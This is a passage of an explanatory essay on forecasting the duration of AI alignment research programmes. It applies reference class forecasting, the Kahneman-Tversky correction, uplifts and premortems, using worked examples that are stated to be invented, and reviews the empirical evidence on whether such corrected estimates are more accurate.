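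Planners also tend to think their projects are more unusual than they are. In a passage that Hanson quoted to Yudkowsky, Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that people will normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar cases. Ignoring what is special about a project can even feel irresponsible. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later called this tendency uniqueness bias. Fox's first estimate for the curriculum is an example. Alignment may be unique in what happens if the work fails, but that has little to do with whether researchers lose months to conferences, leave steps out of their plans or assume the first approach will succeed. Anyone who claims that this project will be different in those ways should bear the burden of proof.

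A separate complaint is that people use the phrase "outside view" for too many things. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) recommends replacing it with a more specific term, such as reference class forecasting, analogy, trend extrapolation, bias correction or a prior (the probability assigned before looking at the details). It opens with someone claiming that people must rely on outside views to understand AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because an outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

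His terms make it easier to see how much evidence each method uses. Dearnaley's comparison with Apollo is an analogy to one past project. The *n*/(*t* + *n*) rule is mostly a prior, with the age of the problem as its only data. The conjectures are a real reference class, though alignment may not belong in it. Multiplying eight years by a past overrun ratio is a bias correction, and the only one of the four methods that uses what Wentworth knows about his own plan. Calling them all "the outside view" would make a guess based on one Moon programme seem as well supported as a record of 2,542 trials.

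## Combining the two estimates into one

Suppose a team taking the inside view estimates that its project will take 8 years, but similar projects that finished took a median of 25. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step procedure in 1977 for combining the two figures. They designed it for an expert working with an analyst, though experts can also question themselves. The project and all its inputs are invented.

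### The five steps

1. Choose a reference class. A broad class supplies more data but may mix very different things, while a narrow one may be so small that the new case falls outside anything seen before. To predict a book's sales, Kahneman and Tversky would probably use other books on the same topic, rather than all novels or only the author's previous books.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. In the example, 40% of the projects never finished, and the rest took a median of 25 years.
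3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The team's inside view is 8 years.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes. The measure is the correlation *r* between estimates and results, which is 0 if the estimates are useless and 1 if they put every case exactly in its place. The example uses 0.5.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average. The lower *r* is, the further it moves.

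In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but similar books sell 4,000 on average. If *r* is 0.6, the publisher should keep 60% of the difference, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

For durations, it is better to do the same calculation with logarithms:

log(corrected) = *r* × log(inside view) + (1 − *r*) × log(class median)

With *r* at 0.5, the corrected estimate is the square root of 8 × 25, or about 14 years. Averaging the years directly would give 16.5. Logarithms suit durations because they place a project that takes three times as long as usual and one that takes a third as long equally far from the usual length.

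The procedure almost never predicts an exceptional result, and an expert might object to that. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. An alignment project may take 8 years when its peers take 25, but most projects that look like it in advance will take more than 8 years.

They also suggested a way to check whether an estimate needs the correction. The expert says what share of the class would have looked more promising than this case, and what share had better results than the estimate. If the two shares are about equal, the expert has made the prediction as extreme as their impression of the case, without allowing for uncertainty. In the example, if the logarithms of the class's durations have a standard deviation of 0.8, only about 8% of the finished projects took 8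 years or less. A team that thinks its project is among the most promising 8% has probably made this mistake.

### How much weight to give the inside view

The best way to estimate *r* is from records. A group that has logged the predicted and actual durations of its past projects can calculate the correlation between their logarithms. Without records, the forecaster can estimate how often she would correctly pick which of two projects will take less time. If that share is *p*, Kahneman and Tversky use 2*p* − 1 as a crude substitute for *r*, so three correct pairs in four give 0.5. This substitute tends to be too low. If the logarithms follow a joint bell curve, three correct pairs in four imply an *r* of about 0.7, and two in three imply 0.5.

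Measured correlations vary widely. The figure for the thesis students in Buehler's study was 0.77, which would bring the example to about 10 years. The investigators running clinical trials could pick the punctual trial out of a pair only 55% of the time. By the 2*p* − 1 rule, that gives an *r* of 0.1, which would bring the example to 22 years. The comparison is loose because the investigators were judging whether trials would be on time, not how long they would last. But someone forecasting a whole alignment programme has never seen one finish, so 0.5 may well be too high. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people tend to overrate how well they can predict, partly because they remember the times a strong first impression turned out to be right.

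A high *r* doesn't rule out bias. *Software Effort Estimation by Analogy and “Regression Toward the Mean”* (Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg), which adapts the correction to software projects, points out that estimates can be consistently too low and still correlate well with the results. A planner whose estimates are always half the true duration has an *r* of 1, so the formula would leave them unchanged. She should first multiply her estimate by her usual overrun ratio and then move the result toward the class median. If the team in the example usually took twice as long as it predicted, its 8 years would become 16, and the corrected estimate would be 20.

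The reference class must also have a single average that its members tend toward. Among 16 software projects, Jørgensen and colleagues found that distributed systems took 7.8 hours of work per unit of functionality, while centralized ones took 2.9. They therefore corrected the estimates for each kind toward its own average. Theoretical alignment research and the testing of current models probably need separate averages too.

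### From a single figure to a chance of success

A planner with a deadline needs to know the chance of meeting it, which depends on the spread of possible durations as well as the median. Kahneman and Tversky calculated the width of the range for one case by multiplying the width for the whole class by √(1 − *r*²). Even with a correlation *r* of 0.4, the range is still 92% as wide, which surprised many of their students. In the example, the class's standard deviation of 0.8 becomes about 0.7.

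Suppose the team wants to finish within 12 years. The natural logarithm of 12 is 0.16, or 0.23 standard deviations, below that of 14.1. About 41% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the team has about a 41% chance of finishing in time if the project succeeds at all. Since 40% of such projects never succeed, the team multiplies 41% by 0.6 and gets about 25%. The chance that the project is finished doesn't reach 50% until about year 28.

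The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*.

| *r* | Median duration if the project succeeds | Chance of success within 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 years | 11% |
| 0.25 | 19 years | 17% |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 24% |
| 0.75 | 11 years | 35% |
| 0.9 | 9 years | 48% |

Using 40% in every row is a simplification. A team with good reason to think its project is safer than most should lower that figure too, but only part of the way, for the same reason that it moves its 8-year estimate only part of the way toward 25 years.

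### Multipliers, uplifts and allowances for setbacks

The simplest alternative is to multiply the inside-view estimate by a past overrun ratio. The surgical trials' ratio of 1.9 turns 8 years into about 15. One drawback is that this method applies the same factor to every estimate, including one that is already pessimistic.

Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into reference class forecasting, a routine for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists three steps: choose a reference class, establish its distribution, and compare the project with that distribution. In practice, planners increase the estimate by a percentage called an uplift, which depends on how much risk of lateness they will accept. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) defines the uplift for a given certainty, such as 80%, as the smallest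 overrun that at least 80% of past projects did not exceed.

The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives schedule uplifts for several kinds of project. For railways, based on 133 projects, the uplift is 20% for a 50% chance of finishing on time and 61% for an 80% chance. These uplifts extend an 8-year estimate to 9.6 and 12.9 years. It describes fewer than 20 past projects as too few for the method, and nobody has a record of 20 finished alignment programmes.

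The railways in this record had all opened, so the 80% assumes that the project will finish. If 40% of such projects never finish, the chance of finishing within 12.9 years is 48%, and no uplift could raise it above 60%.

A planner can also model setbacks directly. Suppose a setback happens once for every two years of work and delays the project by a year. Eight years of work then brings four setbacks, and the project takes 12 years if nothing goes wrong during the extra four. If setbacks are just as common in those four years, there will be two more, which add two years and bring another setback, and so on. The average total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, or 16 years. A group that has logged its past setbacks can use its own rate and delay instead.

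Rules of thumb need no data. Doubling the eight-year estimate gives 16 years, while adding 10%, a common allowance for costs in construction, gives 8.8 years. Doubling is far too much for many ordinary projects, since large software projects overrun by a median of only about 20%, but it may be too little for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

| Method | Extra inputs | Result for an inside view of 8 years |
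|---|---|---|
| Five-step correction | Class median of 25 years, *r* of 0.5 | 14 years |
| Overrun ratio | 1.9, from surgical trials | 15 years |
| Railway uplift, even chance | 20% | 9.6 years |
| Railway uplift, 80% chance | 61% | 12.9 years |
| Setback model | One surprise per two years, costing a year each | 12 years, or 16 if surprises also strike during the extra time |
| Doubling | None | 16 years |
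| Fixed allowance | 10% | 8.8 years |

Several methods give between 12 and 16 years, but they don't confirm one another, because their inputs are either invented or borrowed from other fields. In a real case, the accuracy of the five-step correction depends on the class median, and that of the overrun ratio depends on how closely this team's forecasts resemble the recorded ones. For alignment, the overrun ratio is probably the safer starting point, because estimates of the total time for comparable problems differ so much. A large gap between two methods is also useful. The consultants' transport report notes that when a forecast from past projects differs a lot from one built up from individual risks, the team may have misunderstood its risks.

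### Finding setbacks with a premortem

To use the setback model, a team has to know what might go wrong. In a premortem, its members imagine that the project has already failed and suggest reasons why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, says the exercise makes people less attached to a plan and more alert to early signs of trouble. It also lets people voice doubts they may be reluctant to raise while everyone else is enthusiastic.

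The evidence for premortems is fairly thin. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the 1989 experiment behind this figure found that people gave about 30% *more* reasons, which may or may not have been good ones. In *Improving Planning*, teams of army cadets made fewer errors in field exercises when they used premortems, and planning took no longer. In a second experiment, however, 72 people reviewed a plan for an engineering task, and those who did a premortem did not find significantly more problems or solutions than those who imagined a worst case.

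Finding problems doesn't guarantee that a team will change its plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams through year-long projects. The average team thought of 17.8 reasons why its game might fail, including that it was too complex, and 16.7 remedies, but few teams simplified their designs. Students who had just written down how an assignment might go wrong also kept their optimistic forecasts.

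A planner should therefore turn the list into numbers instead of hoping that it will influence her judgment. She multiplies each setback's probability by the delay it would cause, and adds the results. Suppose the team in the example estimates a 50% chance that a main approach fails, adding two years; a 40% chance that it loses a key colleague, adding one year; and a 70% chance that it discovers a new subproblem, adding a year and a half. The expected delay is 1 + 0.4 + 1.05, or about two and a half years. This brings the average duration to at least ten and a half years, and probably more, since no team thinks of every setback in a premortem.

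### How corrections go wrong

Planners often count the same setbacks twice. The 25-year median in the example already reflects the failed approaches and lost colleagues of past projects, so a team that raises its estimate from 8 years to 14 and then adds four years for surprises has already allowed for some of those surprises. An overrun ratio also includes the effect of surprises. Wentworth said that his slower figure in *The Plan* allowed for both the planning fallacy and negative surprises, which makes sense only if the two allowances don't overlap.

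British officials have rules against this. The UK government's transport report applies its cost uplifts only to estimates that include no allowance for risk. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to lengthen their estimated schedules in line with their organization's past errors, and to reduce that adjustment in proportion as they take steps to prevent particular risks. A research team that arranges a backup for its only source of computing power can likewise lower its allowance a little, but it should add the time spent arranging the backup.

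Correcting an already corrected figure is a similar mistake. If the team moves its estimate to 14 years and then doubles it for the planning fallacy, it gets 28 years, which is longer than the class median even though the team had evidence that its project would be faster than most. This can easily happen when an estimate passes from a researcher to a manager to a funder, and each adds a margin without asking whether the last person did. Jørgensen and colleagues found that software professionals' estimates already allow for uncertainty to some extent, so even a gut estimate may be partly corrected.

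Planners can also correct their median estimate but still underestimate the tail, the chance that the project takes far longer. In the simple setback model, if surprises occur at random, the project has a 95% chance of finishing within 15 years. In the five-step example, a project that succeeds still has a one in ten chance of taking more than 35 years. The setback model's tail is short because the model assumes that every surprise adds exactly a year and that the average rate of surprises is known. People's ranges are usually too narrow as well. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, the true value typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than a quarter of the time, and telling people to widen their ranges helped little.

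Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, take the range from past errors instead. A planner lists the overrun ratios of earlier projects whose estimates were about as uncertain, and cuts off the lowest and highest 5%. If the remaining ratios run from 0.67 to 2.5, an estimate of 8 years becomes a 90% range of about 5 to 20 years. The ratios can mislead if earlier teams treated their estimates as targets and trimmed the work to meet them. *The Green Book* also warns that even an upper limit exceeded by only one project in ten often misses rare, extreme outcomes.

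The hardest error to detect is choosing the inputs to get a convenient answer. A team that wants an estimate of 12 years can get it by raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.64, or by choosing a class with a median of 18 years instead of 25. Neither change would look suspicious. The team should write down its class and its value of *r* before doing the calculation, and then try other defensible values. With class medians from 15 to 40 years and *r* from 0.3 to 0.7, the corrected estimate runs from about 10 to 25 years. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting only 14 years.

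Hofstadter's law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. It isn't literally true, since the students who worked out a forecast from their usual pattern were right on average, but people do tend to correct too little. Kahneman and Tversky explained that when planners add slack to their first estimate, the result usually stays too close to it. Adding slack again has the same problem, so it is better to start from the reference class and adjust for the project.

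The setback model shows another way the law can be right. A planner who allows for four surprises, but not for surprises during the extra four years, will still be late on average. She can fix this by calculating the total delay once, instead of adding margins forever. The total is finite only if a year of work causes less than a year of delay on average. If each surprise added two years instead of one, every year of work would create another year of work, and the expected duration would be infinite.

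### The forecast and the planning target

Someone who fears that AI will arrive early may want to plan for a deadline her research is unlikely to meet. In *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, JJ Hepburn works backward from a forecast of transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society). He assumes a 10% chance that it arrives by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051, but emphasizes that he picked these numbers for convenience.

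Planning for the median, 2051, would leave a 50% chance of being too late, so Hepburn uses 2036. He allows five years to turn an idea into a working system, so the idea is needed by 2031, ten years after his starting point of 2021. He then halves those ten years to account for the planning fallacy, which moves the deadline to 2026.

Halving the time available is the same as assuming an overrun ratio of 2. The result is a target, not a prediction that researchers would solve alignment by 2026. One reader objected that nobody would trust a 2026 solution to work on the AI of 2050, because researchers would have to keep adapting it as AI systems grew. Hepburn answered that 2026 was the planned date for the solution and 2050 was only the median date for AI, which might come much sooner. Another reader said that alignment research is much harder while models are small, and would have wanted a plan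 that included tests on more capable ones. That is a good reason not to schedule every stage early. A plan could aim to finish the theory by the target date and leave time for tests on later models.

The target is not evidence that the team can meet it. In the worked example, the chance of having a solution within Hepburn's ten years is only about 19%. If the team fits a log-normal distribution to his two AI dates and considers the whole range, the chance of having a solution in use before AI arrives is a little over 40%. The first figure shows how badly prepared the team would be if AI came early, and the second is its overall chance of being in time. If 19% is too low, the team can pick a smaller project, find work that can run in parallel or argue for more time. Replacing the 14-year forecast with the five-year target would only hide the problem.

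A target can also lead a team to do unnecessary work. Wentworth argues in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* that a student who wants to be a doctor can safely treat her plan as a list of goals, because the steps are standard. That doesn't work for a problem like alignment, where a team may discover that it doesn't need one of its planned steps. If it finishes the step anyway to stay on schedule, it meets a milestone but gets no closer to a solution.

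### Updating as milestones pass or slip

The estimate should change as the work goes on, but passing a milestone is weak evidence if slow projects often pass it too. Suppose a team gives itself a 25% chance of finishing early. If 80% of early finishers and 50% of all other projects would pass the first milestone on time, passing it raises the chance to 35%, and missing it lowers the chance to 12%. If nearly all projects would pass it, the team learns almost nothing from passing it. Feeling on schedule is usually weak evidence for the same reason. After a year, Wentworth reduced his estimate from eight years to seven because progress felt about right, although he had missed a milestone he had hoped to reach by mid-2022.

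The time a stage takes is more informative. Suppose the example's 8 years consisted of three for theory and five for applying it, and the correction stretches these to 5.3 and 8.8 years. If the theory takes 8 years, the team is 2.7 years behind its corrected schedule. If the team leaves the second stage at 8.8 years, it is treating the delay as entirely bad luck. If it stretches the second stage by the same factor of 1.5 as the first, to 13.3 years, it is assuming that the whole delay came from something that will continue, such as a shortage of good researchers. If stage overruns have a correlation of 0.5, the team should multiply the 8.8 years by the square root of 1.5 and expect 10.8 more years. If the theory takes only three years, the same method gives about 6.6 years for the second stage.

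Estimates should also become more certain as a project advances, though perhaps more slowly than planners hope. Jørgensen and Sjøberg cite old NASA guidelines for software, according to which the true amount of work is within a factor of 2 of the estimate once the requirements are written, 1.4 after preliminary design and 1.1 once the code is written. In the UK transport report, however, the median overrun stayed the same from the first business case to the last, and only the risk of very large overruns fell. One explanation the report gives is that planners stay anchored to their first figures.

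That finding needs some caution, because the schedule uplift for 80% certainty falls by exactly 17 percentage points between the second business case and the third for railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and trains. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the earlier figures probably come from a common adjustment. Still, anchoring is a good reason for a team to redo the whole estimate every year or so instead of making small changes to the old one.

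Time passing without a solution is evidence even when no milestone is due. After 8 years without a solution, the chance that the project in the example will never finish has risen from 40% to 46%, and the median wait if it does finish is about nine more years. After 20 years, the chance that it will never finish is 68%, but the median wait is still about nine years. A team could truthfully report "nine more years" both times, and readers would need the chance of failure to see how much the project's prospects had worsened.

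## Whether corrected estimates have been more accurate

Corrections usually lengthen an estimate. Since most large projects run late, the longer estimate is usually less biased, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. In an invented example, a funder has records of five finished projects that were predicted to take 20 years in total and took 30. She checks how accurate the predictions would have been if she had multiplied each one by 1.5.

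| Project | Predicted | Multiplied by 1.5 | Actual | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 7.5 | 12 | 7 | 4.5 |
| E | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The original predictions were two years too short on average, and the multiplied ones are exactly right on average. But the average size of the error is 3.2 years in both cases, because the correction makes the predictions more accurate for the three late projects and less accurate for the two early ones. The correction also doesn't improve the ranking of the projects, so a funder who wants the quicker of B and E will choose B with or without it, and wait eight years when E would have taken four.

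How much a multiplier helps depends on how similar the overruns are. Suppose the natural logarithms of the projects' overrun ratios (actual time divided by predicted time) have mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The root-mean-square error of the uncorrected estimates, measured in logarithms, is then √(μ² + *s*²), and the best multiplier reduces it to *s*. If projects typically take 1.5 times as long as predicted, μ is about 0.41. The correction then cuts the typical error from a factor of about 1.6 to 1.2 if *s* is 0.2, but only from about 2.5 to 2.2 if *s* is 0.8.

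Many tests of corrected estimates measure only bias, either as the average overrun or as the share of projects that stayed within the estimate.

### Tests on finished projects

The easiest way to test a correction is to apply it to projects that have already finished. In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, Flyvbjerg and two co-authors did this with 18 road projects, leaving out one at a time. They used the other 17 to work out how much to add to the omitted project's cost estimate, then checked whether the larger figure would have covered the actual cost. They published the result for each project, so the size of the errors can also be calculated. The errors below are percentages of the original estimate.

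| Estimate | Average error | Average size of error | Projects within the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 11 points too low | 34 points | 6 of 18 |
| With the uplift for 50% certainty | 5 points too high | 34 points | 9 of 18 |
| With the uplift for 80% certainty | 34 points too high | 41 points | 14 of 18 |

Half the projects stayed within the smaller uplift, as intended. It also halved the average error, but individual estimates were as far off as before. The larger uplift made the errors bigger, so it is a poor forecast, though it would suit an official who must not run out of money.

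The uncorrected estimates in this test leave out the allowance for risk that Hong Kong officials normally added. With that allowance, their early estimates tended to be too high, so a further uplift would have made them less accurate.

The published test covers only costs. Correcting durations can be difficult because the mean and median overruns can be far apart, as they were for the same roads. On average, those projects took 58% longer than their earliest estimates, but adding 26% to the estimates would have given an even chance of finishing on time. In the UK government's transport report, the median schedule overrun of 1,318 information technology projects was zero, so correcting for the median would have left their estimates unchanged. The mean overrun was 28%, even after the analysts had trimmed the extremes.

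Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation runs through a project many times with randomly varied inputs, while earned value management extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

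Later accounts of this test differ on its size. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes data from one construction project, while *Reference Class Forecasting Method in Predicting Construction Project Duration* (Bayram and Al-Jibouri, 2018) gives the number as 56. The review adds that the method performed best only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. The method also scored best on stability, but that means little because it makes one forecast at the start and never changes it.

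For *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which properties make two projects similar, then used the best six to sort 52 real projects into reference classes. In their preliminary results, using these classes to correct forecasts improved time forecasts by 4.3 percentage points on average and cost forecasts by 2.6. The gain for time rose from 2.2 points when they matched projects on one property to 6.9 when they matched them on five. A second version of the correction, which also accounted for how widely past errors varied, overcorrected and made time forecasts 6.4 points worse. The gains are modest and might be smaller on new projects, because the researchers found the best number of properties using the same 52 projects.

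Bayram and Al-Jibouri applied the method to the durations of 643 public buildings in Turkey. They found that the contracts generally allowed too little time, and concluded that reference classes could produce realistic durations for various levels of acceptable risk. They also complained that earlier researchers had not tested their uplifts on projects outside the reference class. An uplift can still leave a large error. In one of their examples, a small school in Izmir had a contract for 79 days and took 412, so even doubling the estimate would have left it more than eight months short.

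*Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs* (2016) is a better test because it scores the forecasts on new cases. It uses 316 Turkish public buildings to set up several forecasting methods and another 104 to compare them on four measures of error. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method for rough estimates before design, probably because planners who know little about their own project have the most to learn from the record of others. Once a detailed design existed, simple regression and a type of neural network were more accurate.

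Some results were unfavourable to the method. In a study of 110 Icelandic transport projects, Fridgeirsson found no urgent reason to adopt it, because the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. In a study of the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants, traditional estimates were sometimes better at moderate levels of certainty, while reference classes tended to be better at high levels. Themsen followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and concluded that the method had not improved its cost estimates. He thought this was because the people applying the correction worked under the same political pressures as everyone else.

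A less biased forecast may not lead to better decisions. Jenkins and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the World Bank had used reference classes to screen 57 hydropower projects. The corrected costs would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and the screening would not have improved the portfolio. A funder who lengthens every alignment estimate runs the same risk of rejecting an approach that would have worked in time.

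Combining the record of past projects with details of the current one seems to work better than using the record alone. *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control*, the 2016 dissertation that includes the Monte Carlo comparison, also tests a method that updates forecasts as a project progresses. That method was more accurate than the best earlier ones, especially when it included a reference class. In simulations by Bordley, a forecast that combined a reference class with a model of the project had a lower error than either alone. The most recent variant, from Zani, Adey and Carroll in 2024, gives more weight to the most relevant past projects. They found it more accurate than the ordinary method in a simulated case, but Cantarelli and colleagues advise caution until others have tested it more widely.

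A class of cases also seems to be a better guide than one or two memorable ones. *The outside view*, by Collins, cites research on private equity by Lovallo and colleagues, in which an outside view predicted better than a few analogies the investor already knew. The predictions were about investments rather than durations, but the result is a reason to be wary of estimates based on Apollo alone.

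### Britain's mandatory uplifts

Tests on finished projects can't show how people behave when they know somebody will correct their estimates. Britain provides some evidence, because it made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 50 large projects from an earlier government study with 39 transport projects approved after the change. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

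Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation instead. Their budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within budget. For the British projects, whose budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time, the figure was 62%.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the uplifts reduced bias. The earlier sample covered large public purchases in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Both of Park's own samples leave out cancelled projects. Budgets after 2003 also include the uplift, so overruns would have fallen even if nobody had become better at estimating.

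The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Park gives no measure of how widely the earlier overruns varied, so we can't tell whether the spread narrowed. The later spread was large, with the 39 British projects running from 58% under budget to 176% over, a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The American projects had a worse record of keeping within budget, but their standard deviation was only 27 points. Projects with private finance had hardly any bias to remove, and their average overrun rose from 1% to 9%, but with 11 projects before and eight after, that could easily be chance.

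None of these results are about time. The Treasury's rule covers durations too, but Park notes that the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs.

The uplifts may also have become too large. In 2012 an official at the department told the researchers who later studied Hong Kong's roads that experience had shown the uplifts were too high compared with what projects actually cost. That would be a success for budget control, but it would also mean a correction based on an old record can stay in use after the errors it was meant to fix are gone.

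The transport report concludes that the method has outperformed conventional ones, provided that the past projects are similar, large and numerous enough. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database incorporates Flyvbjerg's, wrote the report, so it isn't independent. Some of its evidence is also weak. It cites two studies of British offshore wind farms in which reference class forecasting raised the chance of finishing on time and on budget, but any extension of the schedule and budget would have done that.

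### Experiments and forecasting tournaments

Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016), in *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?*, tested the outside view in a randomized experiment. They asked people to estimate how long a software project's features would take to develop and to recommend which features to include in a fixed schedule. Some participants saw how long past work had taken, some took the role of a consultant instead of a developer, some did both and some did neither. Seeing past times and taking the consultant's role each reduced underestimation and made people less likely to pack too many features into the schedule, but neither removed these problems completely. Because the task was a planning exercise, the experiment is evidence about bias rather than about how close each estimate would have come to a real outcome.

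Jørgensen (2004) got a less encouraging result in *Top-down and bottom-up expert estimation of software development effort*. Seven teams of software professionals each estimated one project as a whole and another by adding up its activities. Estimates of the whole seemed accurate only when somebody on the team remembered a very similar finished project. Jørgensen recommended adding up the activities unless the team had such a project to draw on. Alignment researchers rarely have one, at least for theoretical work.

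The best experimental evidence for using comparison classes comes from forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events in a contest sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that, over four years of tournaments, forecasters randomly assigned to receive less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those without it. Part of the training taught people to look for a comparison class before considering the details of a question.

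That gain comes from the whole course, which also taught people to update their forecasts, consult statistical models and review their mistakes. The evidence for comparison classes specifically is correlational. When trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the techniques they had used, the forecasts that relied on comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) later used software to analyse forecasters' written reasons and found that the best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often. But better forecasters may use more of every good technique, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

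The forecasting tournaments are only indirect evidence about research plans, although asking whether something will happen by a certain date is close to asking how long it will take. Most of the questions closed within months and concerned other people's actions, so the forecasters had no plan of their own to be optimistic about. Many of the events also had plenty of precedents, such as earlier elections in the same country, which are more useful for forecasting than the few loosely similar programmes a research planner might have to go on.

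### The dispute over reference class forecasting

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reject much of the theory behind the method. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Love and his co-authors think that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight explain overruns better than systematic bias does. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that large projects have teams of estimators, who may correct one another's optimism. But a whole group can also be wrong in the same direction, as the curriculum team was.

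Flyvbjerg replies that bias is the root cause. He accepts that complexity and changes of scope add to costs, but argues that planners have seen them many times and still fail to allow for them.

If overruns were only random error around a fair estimate, about half of all projects would finish late. In the transport report's data, about 70% of roads, 60% of railways and 50% of information technology projects finished late, so underestimation looks systematic for roads but not for information technology. Either bias or complexity could explain these figures, because unforeseen work nearly always adds time, even for an unbiased planner. Ika, Love and Pinto say in a later paper that both play a part, which seems the most reasonable position.

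A planner can use an overrun ratio without knowing what caused the overruns, as long as the same causes will affect her project. The record of road projects, for example, is a poor guide to alignment research if roads run late mainly because of land purchases and public consultation, which a research group doesn't have, but a better one if they run late because planners leave out steps.

The two sides also disagree about how large overruns are, and the answer depends partly on which estimate they start from. Flyvbjerg measures from the estimate made at the decision to build. In Hong Kong, roads cost 11% more than the estimate from that stage, but 1% less than the last estimate before construction. Measured from the same two stages, their schedules overran by 58% and 18%. Either starting point is acceptable, but a correction is valid only for estimates made at the same stage as those it was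 calculated from. A ratio taken from projects that were ready to build would be too small for an alignment plan that still has to work out its basic concepts.

Another objection is that a generous allowance may cause the spending it was supposed to predict. Managers who have extra money or time tend to use it, and people who expect someone to raise their estimate can lower it first. Love and colleagues call the method a "contingency on a contingency", since planners may already have added a margin. Cantarelli and colleagues worry most about compromise allowances, which may be too small to prevent an overrun but large enough to encourage waste. According to Flyvbjerg's figures, a railway needs 40% more money for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% more for a 90% chance, so an allowance of 20 or 30% would be such a compromise.

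Flyvbjerg's answer is to control who can spend the allowance. In the Hong Kong paper, he and his co-authors suggest that a contract manager could control the first 10%, the project manager another 10%, and whoever oversees all the projects a further 20%. They found no strong evidence that Hong Kong's managers used up their allowances, since half the projects had spent less than their early budgets. However, they called this pattern unusual. Elsewhere, Flyvbjerg recommends rewarding accurate forecasts and penalizing deceptive ones.

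Pooling works less well for time than for money. A funder can move unspent money from one project to another, but if one project finishes six months early, another won't finish sooner unless the first project's staff can help with it.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method works on dishonest estimates. According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of the error. Kahneman thought it would work there too if an independent body did the checking, because the correction is based directly on past results. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman, but they do so only if deception was common before 2003, which the figures can't show.

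The objection that a uniform uplift doesn't rank projects better is harder to answer. The Hong Kong paper says that planners should assume a project will do no better or worse than similar ones unless they have strong evidence otherwise, because their adjustments could bring the bias back. That rule is sensible for setting a total budget, but it gives little help to a funder choosing between two alignment projects of the same kind, since both estimates would grow by the same percentage. Kahneman and Tversky's five-step correction also keeps the projects in the same order, but it can reduce individual errors by pulling the most extreme estimates toward the class median.

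### Open-ended research

No study appears to have compared corrected and naive estimates for open-ended research, where nobody knows at the start whether a method exists. Cantarelli and colleagues describe tests mostly on buildings, transport, energy and software. They also cite a 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma, who found no experimental and statistically validated research on the correction method outside engineering.

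The closest comparison is clinical trials, where the base rate was much more accurate than investigators' forecasts of whether their trials would close on time. But those investigators were very overconfident, and their field has thousands of earlier trials to base a rate on. In Buehler's tutorial experiment, the correction removed the bias but did not otherwise make the estimates more accurate.

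Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) recommend using reference classes of other projects with similar novelty and complexity. Alignment planners would have to do something similar. The proposal is reasonable, but nobody can check its accuracy until somebody builds a plant.

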